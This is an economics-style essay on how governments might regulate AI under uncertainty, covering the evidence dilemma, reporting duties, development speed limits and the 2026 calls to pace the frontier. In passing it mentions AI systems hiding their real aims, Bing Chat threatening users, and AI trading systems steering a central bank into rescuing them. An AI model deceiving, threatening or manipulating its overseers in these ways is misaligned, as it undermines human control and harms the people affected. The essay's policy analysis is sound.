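A regulator can also learn from its own rule, a benefit that Brainard's formula omits. For example, suppose the unwanted risk is 10 units in each of two years, and each unit of strictness again removes 1 or 3 units with equal probability. An outside disturbance adds between −5 and 5 units, with every value equally likely.

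The two possible effects lead to outcomes 2*r* units apart, and the disturbance spans 10 units, so the chance that the first year's outcome reveals the true effect is *r*/5. It rises from 20% at strictness 1 to 100% at strictness 5. A regulator that has learned the effect can hit its target in the second year, apart from the disturbance. One that hasn't faces Brainard's problem again, with an expected loss of 20. Leaving out the disturbance's own contribution, the loss over both years is

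(10 − 2*r*)² + *r*² + 20(1 − *r*/5)

The best strictness in the first year is 4.4. This is above Brainard's 4 because the regulator learns more from a stricter rule, but below the 5 it would choose if it ignored its uncertainty.

Wieland (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, found the same pattern for a central bank. The natural rate is the level of unemployment at which inflation is stable, and economists can only estimate it. Plausible estimates for the United States in 1990 spanned about 2.5 percentage points. Wieland's bank was also unsure how strongly unemployment affects inflation and how persistent inflation is. Its best policy was more aggressive than Brainard's, but usually milder than that of a bank that ignored its uncertainty.

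The exceptions arose when the bank was very uncertain and inflation was already close to its target. Something similar can happen in the two-year example. If the unwanted risk is 1 this year but will be 10 next year, Brainard's formula gives a strictness of 0.4 for this year, and a regulator that knew the effect was 2 would choose 0.5. The best choice is stricter than both, at 0.8, because it improves the regulator's chance of knowing what its rule does before the large risk arrives. A government that expects much more dangerous models in a few years therefore has some reason to try out a pre-release test now, even if the test would find little wrong with current models.

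Wieland also found that the bank should experiment less when businesses and workers look ahead and adjust to its policy. AI companies look ahead too, and may behave differently during a trial than they would under a permanent rule. The regulator also learns nothing from an experiment if it doesn't measure the result. If it raised a standard in the same month that a new generation of models appeared, it would be hard to tell which had changed the risk.

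### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice governments face on AI the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. These resemble the two irreversible mistakes in the earlier example, never lifting a moratorium and releasing a technology that can't be withdrawn.

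The time it takes to pass a law makes the dilemma worse. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. If a law takes two years to pass and unwanted risk doubles each year, lawmakers have to start when the risk is a quarter of the level they want to keep it from exceeding. They will have to argue for the law with evidence of a much smaller problem than the one they fear. In July 2026, a UN panel reported that policymakers were struggling to keep pace with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

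The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Preparing for this risk would take years of technical research and institution-building. If AI progresses very fast and systems commonly hide their real aims, a government that waits until the risk is clear might not have enough time to prepare. But the report also notes that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

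Acting quickly has also caused problems. Some laws and policies require extra safeguards for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't count. Bengio and colleagues cite this as an example of how the technology can change while governments are still working on a policy.

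### Acting on demonstrated harm

Some people want evidence of harm before regulators impose restrictions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is often cited for this view because he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

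In the same message, however, which Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes at greater length, Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails. He objected to a solution that was not informed by an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also thought a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected the implication that it had no empirical basis.

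*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an essay by a software engineer who writes as prof serious, states the view more clearly. It argues against regulating speculative harms and for reacting quickly to evidence of real ones. Restrictions may prevent the experiments that would show how large a risk is, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. They can also shape a young technology's design in ways that outlast the rule. Howell prefers rules on specific uses, with compensation for unforeseen harm, for a similar reason.

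The worry that caution preserves uncertainty is sound when people can learn about a system only by using it. In the opening example, a ban during which nobody learns anything is worth 0.4 if it ends after a year, and nothing if it never ends. But the argument doesn't apply to rules that produce evidence, and the essay recommends several. It proposes an observatory with access to companies' data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to agencies that can restrict a use quickly. Evidence from tests and near misses should allow action before anyone suffers harm. Companies may not hand over such data unless a law requires it, so the proposal calls for some regulation before any harm occurs.

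### Can governments trust the evidence they have?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence would lead governments to neglect certain risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count openly insulting statements about a group of people more easily than they can detect subtle differences in how a model describes that group.

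A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes. A shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on each flight has a 63% chance of nine successes in a row. The models above correctly treat a lack of accidents as evidence of safety, but nine flights without an accident are only weak evidence that the risk is small.

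Casper and colleagues' main historical precedent is tobacco. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and helped to run its campaign of denial, later broke with the company and called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also note that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to technology companies.

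This history gives governments good reason not to let an industry decide when the evidence is sufficient, but it is a weaker argument for restricting AI. By 1965, there was already strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies' strategy was to cast doubt on it. There is little evidence for some of the worst AI risks. In all of these precedents, the danger also turned out to be real. Winter and Bullock choose a different precedent, nuclear power. They think excessive regulation of it probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leaving countries dependent on more polluting fuels. Nobody can tell from a few famous cases how often early warnings about a technology prove correct.

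### Requiring the evidence

Casper and colleagues propose that governments use regulation to get the evidence they lack. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

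They list 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, report on internal and external risk assessments, and document their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. Developers would also report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who reveal violations. By their count, as of February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals. The United Kingdom and the United States each met one, by having an institute.

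Most of the goals that Casper and colleagues propose require companies to keep records, which companies may otherwise avoid. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible danger could help the other side in a lawsuit, so a company that looks for problems and records them may be worse off in court than one that doesn't. A legal duty to keep records removes the advantage of not keeping them. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's records with its competitors' records, which no country on their list allowed.

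In the example at the start of this section, deploying now was worth 2. If a duty to report incidents allowed the regulator to withdraw a harmful technology after half the damage, deploying now would be worth 5. The duty would be worth having if its burden were less than 3, even though it would not stop any technology from being released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also asks governments to require transparency and reporting from frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed Newsom's veto, started from the evidence dilemma, and the state has since passed a transparency law.

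One objection is that 15 duties add up to a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. That answer is fair for large companies, but less so for a small one under the same rules. Another objection is that reporting duties will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that restrictions were necessary, and that evidence-based policy should work this way. An opponent could still worry that officials will exaggerate what the reports show, or use their powers just because they have them.

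A more serious limit is that information is valuable only if it can change a decision. Incident reports don't help an agency that has nobody who understands them or no power to respond. They also arrive too late if the first incident is catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues find that China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, but that there is still little evidence of how well companies' risk management works in practice.

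### Building capacity before restricting

*Radical Optionality* addresses the first of these limits. It advises governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now while building the ability to regulate well later. The paper assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that some government oversight is inevitable and that building the institutions for it will take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

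Winter and Bullock, like Casper and colleagues, call for reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. They would also have governments test models themselves, hire more experts than they currently need and help companies protect their models from theft. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on this, since even a small chance of improving such a transition would justify the cost. The burden on companies could remain light. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months.

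They also want rules that an agency can update without a new law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed another bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much sooner. Flexible rules lower the chance that a government gets stuck with a mistake.

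Critics object to the plan from both sides. Libertarians fear that a government with the tools to regulate will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter article on the same idea, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule out abuse, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public one day demands action. People already convinced that strict rules would do more good than harm think the plan doesn't go far enough. Bullock replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That is true if governments build capacity in addition to what they would otherwise do, but not if lawmakers build it instead of passing a restriction they would have passed.

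The plan also has difficulty with decisions that remove options. Winter and Bullock want to protect model weights from theft, but nobody can recall published weights either. A government that wants to keep its options open may therefore have to restrict some releases now, even if its general policy is to restrict later.

### Would regulators use the capacity in time?

The power to stop a harmful technology is worth something only if the regulator uses it. Suppose that a well-prepared regulator could stop the technology after 5 units of damage instead of 30. Deploying now would be worth 7 if the regulator always acted in time, compared with 2 for an unprepared government. If it acted in time in only half of cases, deploying now would be worth 4.5, which would still justify considerable spending on preparation. But the regulator would have to act in time in at least 88% of cases to match the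 6.4 from waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful before deploying it.

A regulator that waits for more evidence could act late, because the evidence may remain ambiguous and many businesses may come to depend on the product and lobby against its withdrawal. One reader of Bullock's article liked how it separates building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, but thought that deciding would be harder. Another doubted that the United States could build the capacity at all. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and this second reader thought the ruling would make it hard to keep an expert staff at the commission, which has handled much of the country's technology regulation.

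Winter and Bullock mention that *if-then commitments*, rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, could help. For example, a law could require companies to stop offering a model to the public if tests show that it gives amateurs substantial help in making a biological weapon. Lawmakers would decide on the response before any company had such a model to defend, and the rule would impose little burden if the condition never arose. It would also cut the delay between evidence and action from years to perhaps weeks. But someone has to choose the condition years ahead, and the rule will fail if the tests miss the danger.

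## What changes when companies know more than the regulator and anticipate its moves?

In most of the models so far, the unwanted risk is given and the regulator chooses how strongly to respond to it. But AI developers plan years ahead, can often guess what a regulator will do, and know more than it does about their own systems. A restrained response can then have effects that Brainard's formula leaves out.

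### The cautiousness bias

Central banks regularly deal with anticipation, because businesses that expect high inflation raise their own prices. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, added this effect to Brainard's problem. In their basic model, each percentage point of expected inflation adds a point to actual inflation. The bank can see the shock pushing prices up but is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation, so it offsets only part of the shock.

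If the shock is a surprise, Brainard's advice holds. If people anticipated it, they know that the bank will leave part of it uncorrected, so they expect more inflation. That expectation itself raises inflation, and the bank has to respond to that as well.

The same thing can happen in the regulator's example. Suppose *x* = 10, each unit of strictness removes 1 or 3 units of risk with equal probability, and each unit of risk that companies expect the regulator to leave in place adds one unit to the risk the regulator faces. The regulator should then remove 80% of that risk on average, according to Brainard's formula.

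| Risk that companies expect to remain | Risk the regulator faces | Best strictness | Average risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 12.4 | 4.96 | 2.48 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, companies' expectations are correct, so nothing changes after that. The regulator ends up at strictness 5, which it would have chosen if it had no doubts, but it still misses its target by 2.5 on average. Its expected loss is 31.25. If it had ignored its doubts and companies had known that it would, strictness 5 would have hit the target on average, and the expected loss would have been 25. Dupraz and colleagues call this result the *cautiousness bias*.

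When a central bank should act depends on how people form their expectations of inflation. If people update their expectations slowly, the bank can hold back at first, but it has to catch up once they notice that inflation is off target. If businesses look ahead when they set prices, the bank has to act more strongly from the start.

A central bank can avoid the bias by committing in advance to respond fully to shocks that people can foresee, while still responding cautiously to surprises. If it can't commit credibly, the government can appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. That person will overreact to surprises, but in the basic model it is worth appointing someone at least slightly less worried unless every shock is a surprise. The model gives no estimate of how much harm the bias does in practice, so a central bank can't use it to decide how far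 to depart from Brainard's advice.

### Would AI developers react in the same way?

For the bias to arise with AI, developers would have to know in advance that the regulator will hold back, and take more risk as a result. For example, a company that expects a lenient safety test might hire fewer safety researchers or start a larger training run. The regulator would also have to decide after companies have made these choices and it can no longer influence them, and be willing to tighten the rule in response.

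Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on the size of the reaction. If each unit of risk that companies expected to remain added only half a unit, the regulator would choose a strictness of about 4.4, for an expected loss of 24.7, slightly less than the 25 it would get by ignoring its doubts. In this example, restraint is worthwhile as long as the reaction is below about 0.53 units, but the true figure for AI developers is unknown.

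Competition could make the reaction large, because a company that expects its rivals to get away with cutting corners has more reason to cut them itself. But announcing a strict rule long before it takes effect could also increase the risk in the meantime, because developers may rush to release their systems first, especially if the rule exempts existing systems, as the EU's rule will.

A government could write its response into law as an if-then commitment, which would leave officials less room to soften it later. But companies can lobby to amend the law, so the commitment is credible only to the extent that the law is hard to change.

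### Why a tax may not stop an optimistic developer

Developers also see evidence that the regulator doesn't. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a developer that scales up a new technology and privately learns along the way whether it is harmful. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, or how quickly. Even with the same information, the developer would want to go further than the regulator, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The development can't be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a minimax-style policy, the one with the best worst case across all the ways the developer might learn.

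A tax on each stage of development may not be enough. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the technology is safe, in which case each stage is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society as a whole. If the technology is harmful, the total harm triples with each stage, from 3 after the first to 9 after the second and 27 after the third, but the developer loses only 1 per stage. Each stage of a harmful technology has a 50% chance of warning the developer, who then stops.

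Suppose the government charges a tax of 9 per stage. A developer that couldn't learn would stay out, because a stage is worth only 7.8 on average. But a developer that can learn has a reason to start. After two stages without a warning, the chance that the technology is harmful falls from 20% to about 6%, and the next stage is worth about 9.35, which is more than the tax. The developer grows slightly more confident with every stage and has no reason to stop unless it gets a warning.

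The developer is usually right to be confident, since the chance that it reaches the fifteenth stage with a harmful technology is only about 1 in 82,000. But the harm in that case would exceed 14 million, because it triples with each stage. The chance of having missed the harm only halves with each stage, so society should expect to lose about 230 overall if it lets the developer go that far. Raising the tax doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently confident developer will continue at any tax below 10, and a tax above 10 will stop even a developer that knows its technology is safe.

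Koh and Sanguanmoo show that for a wide class of policies, including a constant tax, the worst case is one where warnings come just often enough that a developer that hasn't had one is barely willing to continue. In some versions of the model, the regulator's expected loss then has no limit. They think this pattern of warnings is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, since each year without a disaster makes the developer more optimistic.

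### Free experimentation up to a cap

The policy with the best guarantee in the model has a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for each stage, and a hard cap on how far the developer can go. Below the cap, the regulator wants the developer to act on what it learns. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so if it learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A charge for each stage would make the developer give up on some technologies that are worth continuing. At the cap, the developer has to stop however confident it is, because the regulator can't tell whether that confidence is justified.

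In the example, a regulator with no further information would allow three stages, for an expected gain of 18.6. With a cap of three stages, society can expect at least that much no matter how the developer learns. If the developer gets warnings half the time, as above, the expected gain rises to 21.9. The example leaves out the fee, which in the paper passes the developer's expected gain to the regulator. The regulator therefore takes that gain into account when it sets the cap.

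This policy resembles a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can test new products under supervision without following all the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set one up for financial technology, and the EU AI Act requires member states to create them for AI. The theory supports letting companies experiment freely inside the sandbox only if its boundary is firm. A tax that rises steeply enough would also protect the regulator, since at some point it stops even a confident developer.

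A fixed cap will hold back some safe technologies. After three stages without a warning, the chance of harm in the example is only 3%, and a regulator that knew this would allow two more stages. But the regulator can't rely on the developer's report that it has seen no warnings, because the developer would have a reason to say so even if it had seen some. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that regulators move the cap when they learn something themselves, which makes their own expertise valuable.

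### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. They learn only by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and only by using the technology in Gans's main model. The two ways of learning can depend on each other. For instance, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years.

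The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology this year if it were running the project itself, given what it knows and what it expects to learn. It sets that level as the cap for the year, and the developer may choose to stay below it. The next year, the regulator sets a new cap in the same way, using what it has learned since.

Suppose the warnings in the example become public, perhaps through incident reports. The regulator might allow three stages in the first year, then raise the cap to five if there were no warnings or allow no further growth if there were one. This leaves out what the regulator might learn in later years. If another year was likely to reveal the danger even without further development, the regulator should start with a lower cap.

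Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee even if the regulator is also unsure how much the developer stands to gain or lose. A developer that stays below the limit either has seen bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the developer is more eager than society, its reasons for slowing down are good enough for society too.

The regulator doesn't have to commit to the speed limit in advance, because it would choose it afresh each year. With many other policies, it could be tempted to change its mind. For example, a developer might hold back for a while to win softer treatment, or a penalty that once looked useful might serve no purpose after the technology had advanced. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon.

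The central bank in Dupraz and colleagues' model does better if it can commit itself, because expectations raise inflation before the bank acts. Commitment doesn't matter here because a developer's expectations can't take the technology past the cap. It would matter if developers could respond to an expected loosening in some way the cap didn't cover, such as by neglecting safety research.

Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's results also depend on the regulator being able to measure how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap. Their model has only one developer, so it leaves out foreign competitors who could carry on when that developer stops. The technology in the model is irreversible, which fits published model weights better than a chatbot its maker can withdraw. The case for a cap is much weaker when a company can undo the harm. The regulator must also assign a probability to the technology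 being safe, though not to the different ways the developer might learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory implies that if developers bear too little of the risk, a limit on speed is a good way to deal with it, but not that a government should impose a tight limit now. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Writing in June 2026, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

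### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,171 signatories. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

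The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down later, an "option to buy time", rather than for a slowdown now. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A model with a single developer leaves out this pressure. Companies may press ahead even if they would all prefer a slower race, and a limit that applied to everyone could then help them as well as the public.

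Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies who have roughly the same access as employees.

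Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building a series of ever better systems without human understanding. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

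Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, the proposal would slow development without stopping it, and an agency could revise it. The embedded evaluators would help that agency learn what companies know. Amodei wants time to reduce the danger, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model is about gaining time to learn about it. But they show that their result still holds when harmful technologies can become safe over time.

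A waiting period limits how often a company can move to a new generation of models, but not how much each generation improves. A 60-day wait allows about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. If each generation were 20% better at AI research than the last, six would triple that ability and four would double it. But if companies responded to the longer wait by making each generation 50% better, four would multiply it by five. A cap on capabilities would avoid this, but officials would have to measure capabilities, which is much harder than counting days.

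Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei proposes, companies might avoid it by improving their models in small steps.

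Lifland welcomes the idea but considers the period too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to manage that without an international agreement. Amodei appears to think a slowdown at home could achieve much more. They disagree mostly about how quickly researchers can learn to make very advanced AI safe, which is an input to a theory of speed limits.

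### Is it regulatory capture?

In the September essay, Amodei mentions that critics have called Anthropic's support for regulation "regulatory capture," in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. After the November essay, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a proposed cutoff for safety rules at 10²⁵ computing operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models use about a hundred times that much computation, so the costs would also fall on smaller developers, which could afford them less easily than richer laboratories.

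The objection to the cutoff is reasonable, but a government could address it by raising the cutoff or exempting small companies. The objection is less persuasive against the waiting period, which would restrict the companies with the most capable models first and give their rivals time to catch up. A leading company might still gain if the rules as a whole made it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

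Some critics who favour regulation are suspicious for a related reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach partly answers this concern, because the regulator sets the limit from its own information, whatever the company's motives. A government could therefore accept a waiting period without accepting Amodei's figure of 60 to 90 days.

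Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. An advantage of liability is that the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows. But it deters less when the harm could exceed what a company owns or appear long after the decision that caused it. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that limited payments after the fact reduce but don't remove the conflict between developer and regulator. Amodei similarly wants regulation in addition to liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

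### When the overseen understand the overseer better

In all of these models, the regulator understands what kind of thing it doesn't know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, considers a regulator that doesn't. Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, distinguishes *asymmetric information* from *asymmetric understanding*. With asymmetric information, one side knows more facts, but both describe the world in the same terms. With asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will react, but the other lacks the concepts to follow the first side's decisions and so keeps misreading them.

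Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was a mistake and saw only later how strong it was. Once people worked out the idea behind the move, the asymmetry disappeared. Brunnermeier worries about markets in which it would persist. AI trading systems could learn from every speech and decision a central bank has made, while the bank couldn't work out why the systems trade as they do. The systems might even steer the bank into a position where it had to rescue them.

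A finely adjusted rule becomes a liability when companies know more than the regulator, because they can exploit each exemption and special case, and the regulator may not notice. Discretion isn't much better, because an AI system can find patterns in decisions that officials believe they are making case by case. Brunnermeier therefore favours simple rules that are also strict, because a simple rule with room for judgement would bring the discretion back.

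The baseline example can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose half of all AI systems carry 10 units of unwanted risk, the other half carry none, and each unit of strictness removes 2 units of risk. A targeted rule applies strictness 5 to the dangerous systems and 0 to the others, which gives zero loss if the regulator can tell them apart. The best uniform rule applies strictness 2.5 to every system. Its average squared loss is 25, because it is too weak for half the systems and too strong for the rest.

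The targeted rule gets worse if developers can make some dangerous systems look safe, and it becomes worse than the uniform rule once they can disguise more than half of them. If unwanted risk counts three times as much as needless protection, the best uniform strictness rises to 3.75, and the uniform rule beats the targeted one once developers can disguise more than a quarter of the dangerous systems. A regulator could do better than either rule by being somewhat stricter with systems that look safe, but it would need to know how many were disguised, which it wouldn't under asymmetric understanding.

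This also raises a problem for the adaptive speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that developers can't influence the evidence the regulator learns from. If developers can, a limit that loosens after favorable evidence gives them a reason to produce it. The regulator might then do better to revise the limit rarely, and only on evidence that companies can't easily influence.

### Off switches and human fallbacks

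Brunnermeier doubts that authorities could rely on a switch that turns AI trading off. Automated traders provide most of the market's liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers, so shutting them off suddenly would leave other investors with half-finished trades and unprotected positions. The switch may be impossible to use once an economy depends on these systems, and Brunnermeier calls it partly an illusion. He also sees little protection in requiring people to approve large trades, because they stop checking when they have too many to approve and blindly approve decisions they can't understand.

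His remedy is to keep some markets in which only people trade. If the AI market failed, essential business could move there, and people would still have the skills to run it. This fallback makes the authorities' off switch more credible.

The earlier example of a technology with a 20% chance of harm shows what such a fallback could be worth. Deploying the technology was worth 7.4 if the regulator could withdraw it after 3 units of damage. If hospitals and banks have come to rely on it, so that withdrawing it causes another 20 units of disruption, deployment is worth only 3.4. A fallback that cost 1 unit to maintain and cut the disruption to 5 units would raise the value to 5.4. Without a fallback, the regulator would leave the harmful technology running if the disruption exceeded 27 units, because the disruption would outweigh the harm still to come.

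Brunnermeier concedes that these measures have drawbacks. Dividing a market makes it less liquid and spreads risk less widely in normal times. Simple, strict rules penalise good and bad risks alike, which he calls "a retreat". Central banks that bypassed markets and intervened directly would play a larger part in the economy and have less precise control over it.

He also describes the paper as speculative and thinks that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the dangers. He doesn't conclude that AI development has to slow down, because society could narrow the gap by improving its understanding faster. His argument is about preparing for an extreme case in finance, and it gives AI regulators more reason to maintain fallbacks in hospitals, banks and power grids than to apply strict, uniform rules to every AI product. A fallback has to exist before anyone needs it, but a regulator can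 wait to simplify its rules until it finds companies exploiting the complicated ones, as long as it can still detect the exploitation.

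## What if the regulator's measurements are wrong?

In most of the examples so far, the regulator has a figure for the unwanted risk, *x*, but is unsure about *k*, the effect of its rule. In practice, the regulator has to estimate *x* from tests, company reports and incident counts, which can be wrong even when it knows exactly what its rule would do.

### How much weight does a noisy reading deserve?

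Garga and colleagues take the standard answer from a 2003 paper by Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford. The policymaker first combines its indicators into a best estimate, giving less weight to the noisier ones. It then responds as fully as if that estimate were certain, which is certainty equivalence again.

Suppose the regulator expected no unwanted risk before testing, and a test then reads 10. The weight it should give the test is

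weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the test's error)

If the prior estimate and the test are equally reliable, the weight on the test is one half. The estimate is then 5, and the best strictness falls from 5 to 2.5. If the variance of the test's error is three times the prior's variance, the weight is a quarter and the best strictness is 1.25.

If both variances were 25, a regulator that took every test reading at face value would have an average squared miss of 25, and so would one that ignored the test. Giving the test half the weight would cut that average to 12.5.

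Giving a reading only partial weight can also lead the regulator to a stricter rule than the reading suggests. If each recent generation of models had been riskier than the last, the regulator might have expected 10 units before testing. A reading of 0 would then give an estimate of 5, and the regulator should apply a strictness of 2.5 to a model that passed its test.

A regulator should give its measurements more weight as it collects more of them. If its initial estimate was 0 and four independent tests all read 10, it should raise its estimate to 8 and set strictness at 4. Garga and colleagues note that policy may therefore change slowly because the policymaker is still learning, even though it always acts fully on its current estimate.

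### Errors that don't average out

Extra tests help when their errors are independent, because those errors tend to cancel. But suppose the true risk is 10 and every test understates it by 6, perhaps because the tests all cover familiar kinds of misuse and the danger is new. As the regulator runs more tests, it grows more confident, but its estimate settles at the average reading of 4. Its strictness then settles at 2, which leaves 6 units of unwanted risk.

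A regulator that suspects its tests share an error should limit the weight it gives them, however many there are. If the prior variance is 25 and the shared error could also have a variance of 25, the weight should never exceed one half. But the regulator needs some reason to suspect a shared error, and agreement between the tests doesn't rule one out, because tests with the same flaw will agree.

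### What the Federal Reserve believed in the 1970s

Inflation in the United States began to climb in the late 1960s and got much worse in the 1970s. Economists call this the Great Inflation and generally count it among the Federal Reserve's worst failures.

A central bank setting interest rates wants to know how much spare capacity the economy has. Economists measure this by the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and its *potential output*, which is roughly what it can produce without raising inflation. A negative gap means there is spare capacity. Nobody can observe potential output directly.

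In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for interest rates, now called the *Taylor rule*:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

Taylor's rule matched what the Federal Reserve had done between 1987 and 1992, a period most economists considered a success. Taylor later applied the rule to the 1970s and found that the Federal Reserve had kept interest rates well below what it prescribed. This suggested that following the rule would have prevented the inflation of that decade.

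Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, objected that Taylor had used figures that nobody had at the time. Orphanides used government publications to reconstruct what an informed reader could have known in each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979. With those figures, the Taylor rule gives interest rates close to the ones the Federal Reserve set.

The main reason is that the official figures overstated spare capacity, by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and more than 10 by 1975, compared with later estimates. The rule gives the output gap a weight of one half, so these errors lowered the recommended interest rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 by 1975. The figures also understated inflation by over a point in the two years before it accelerated in 1974.

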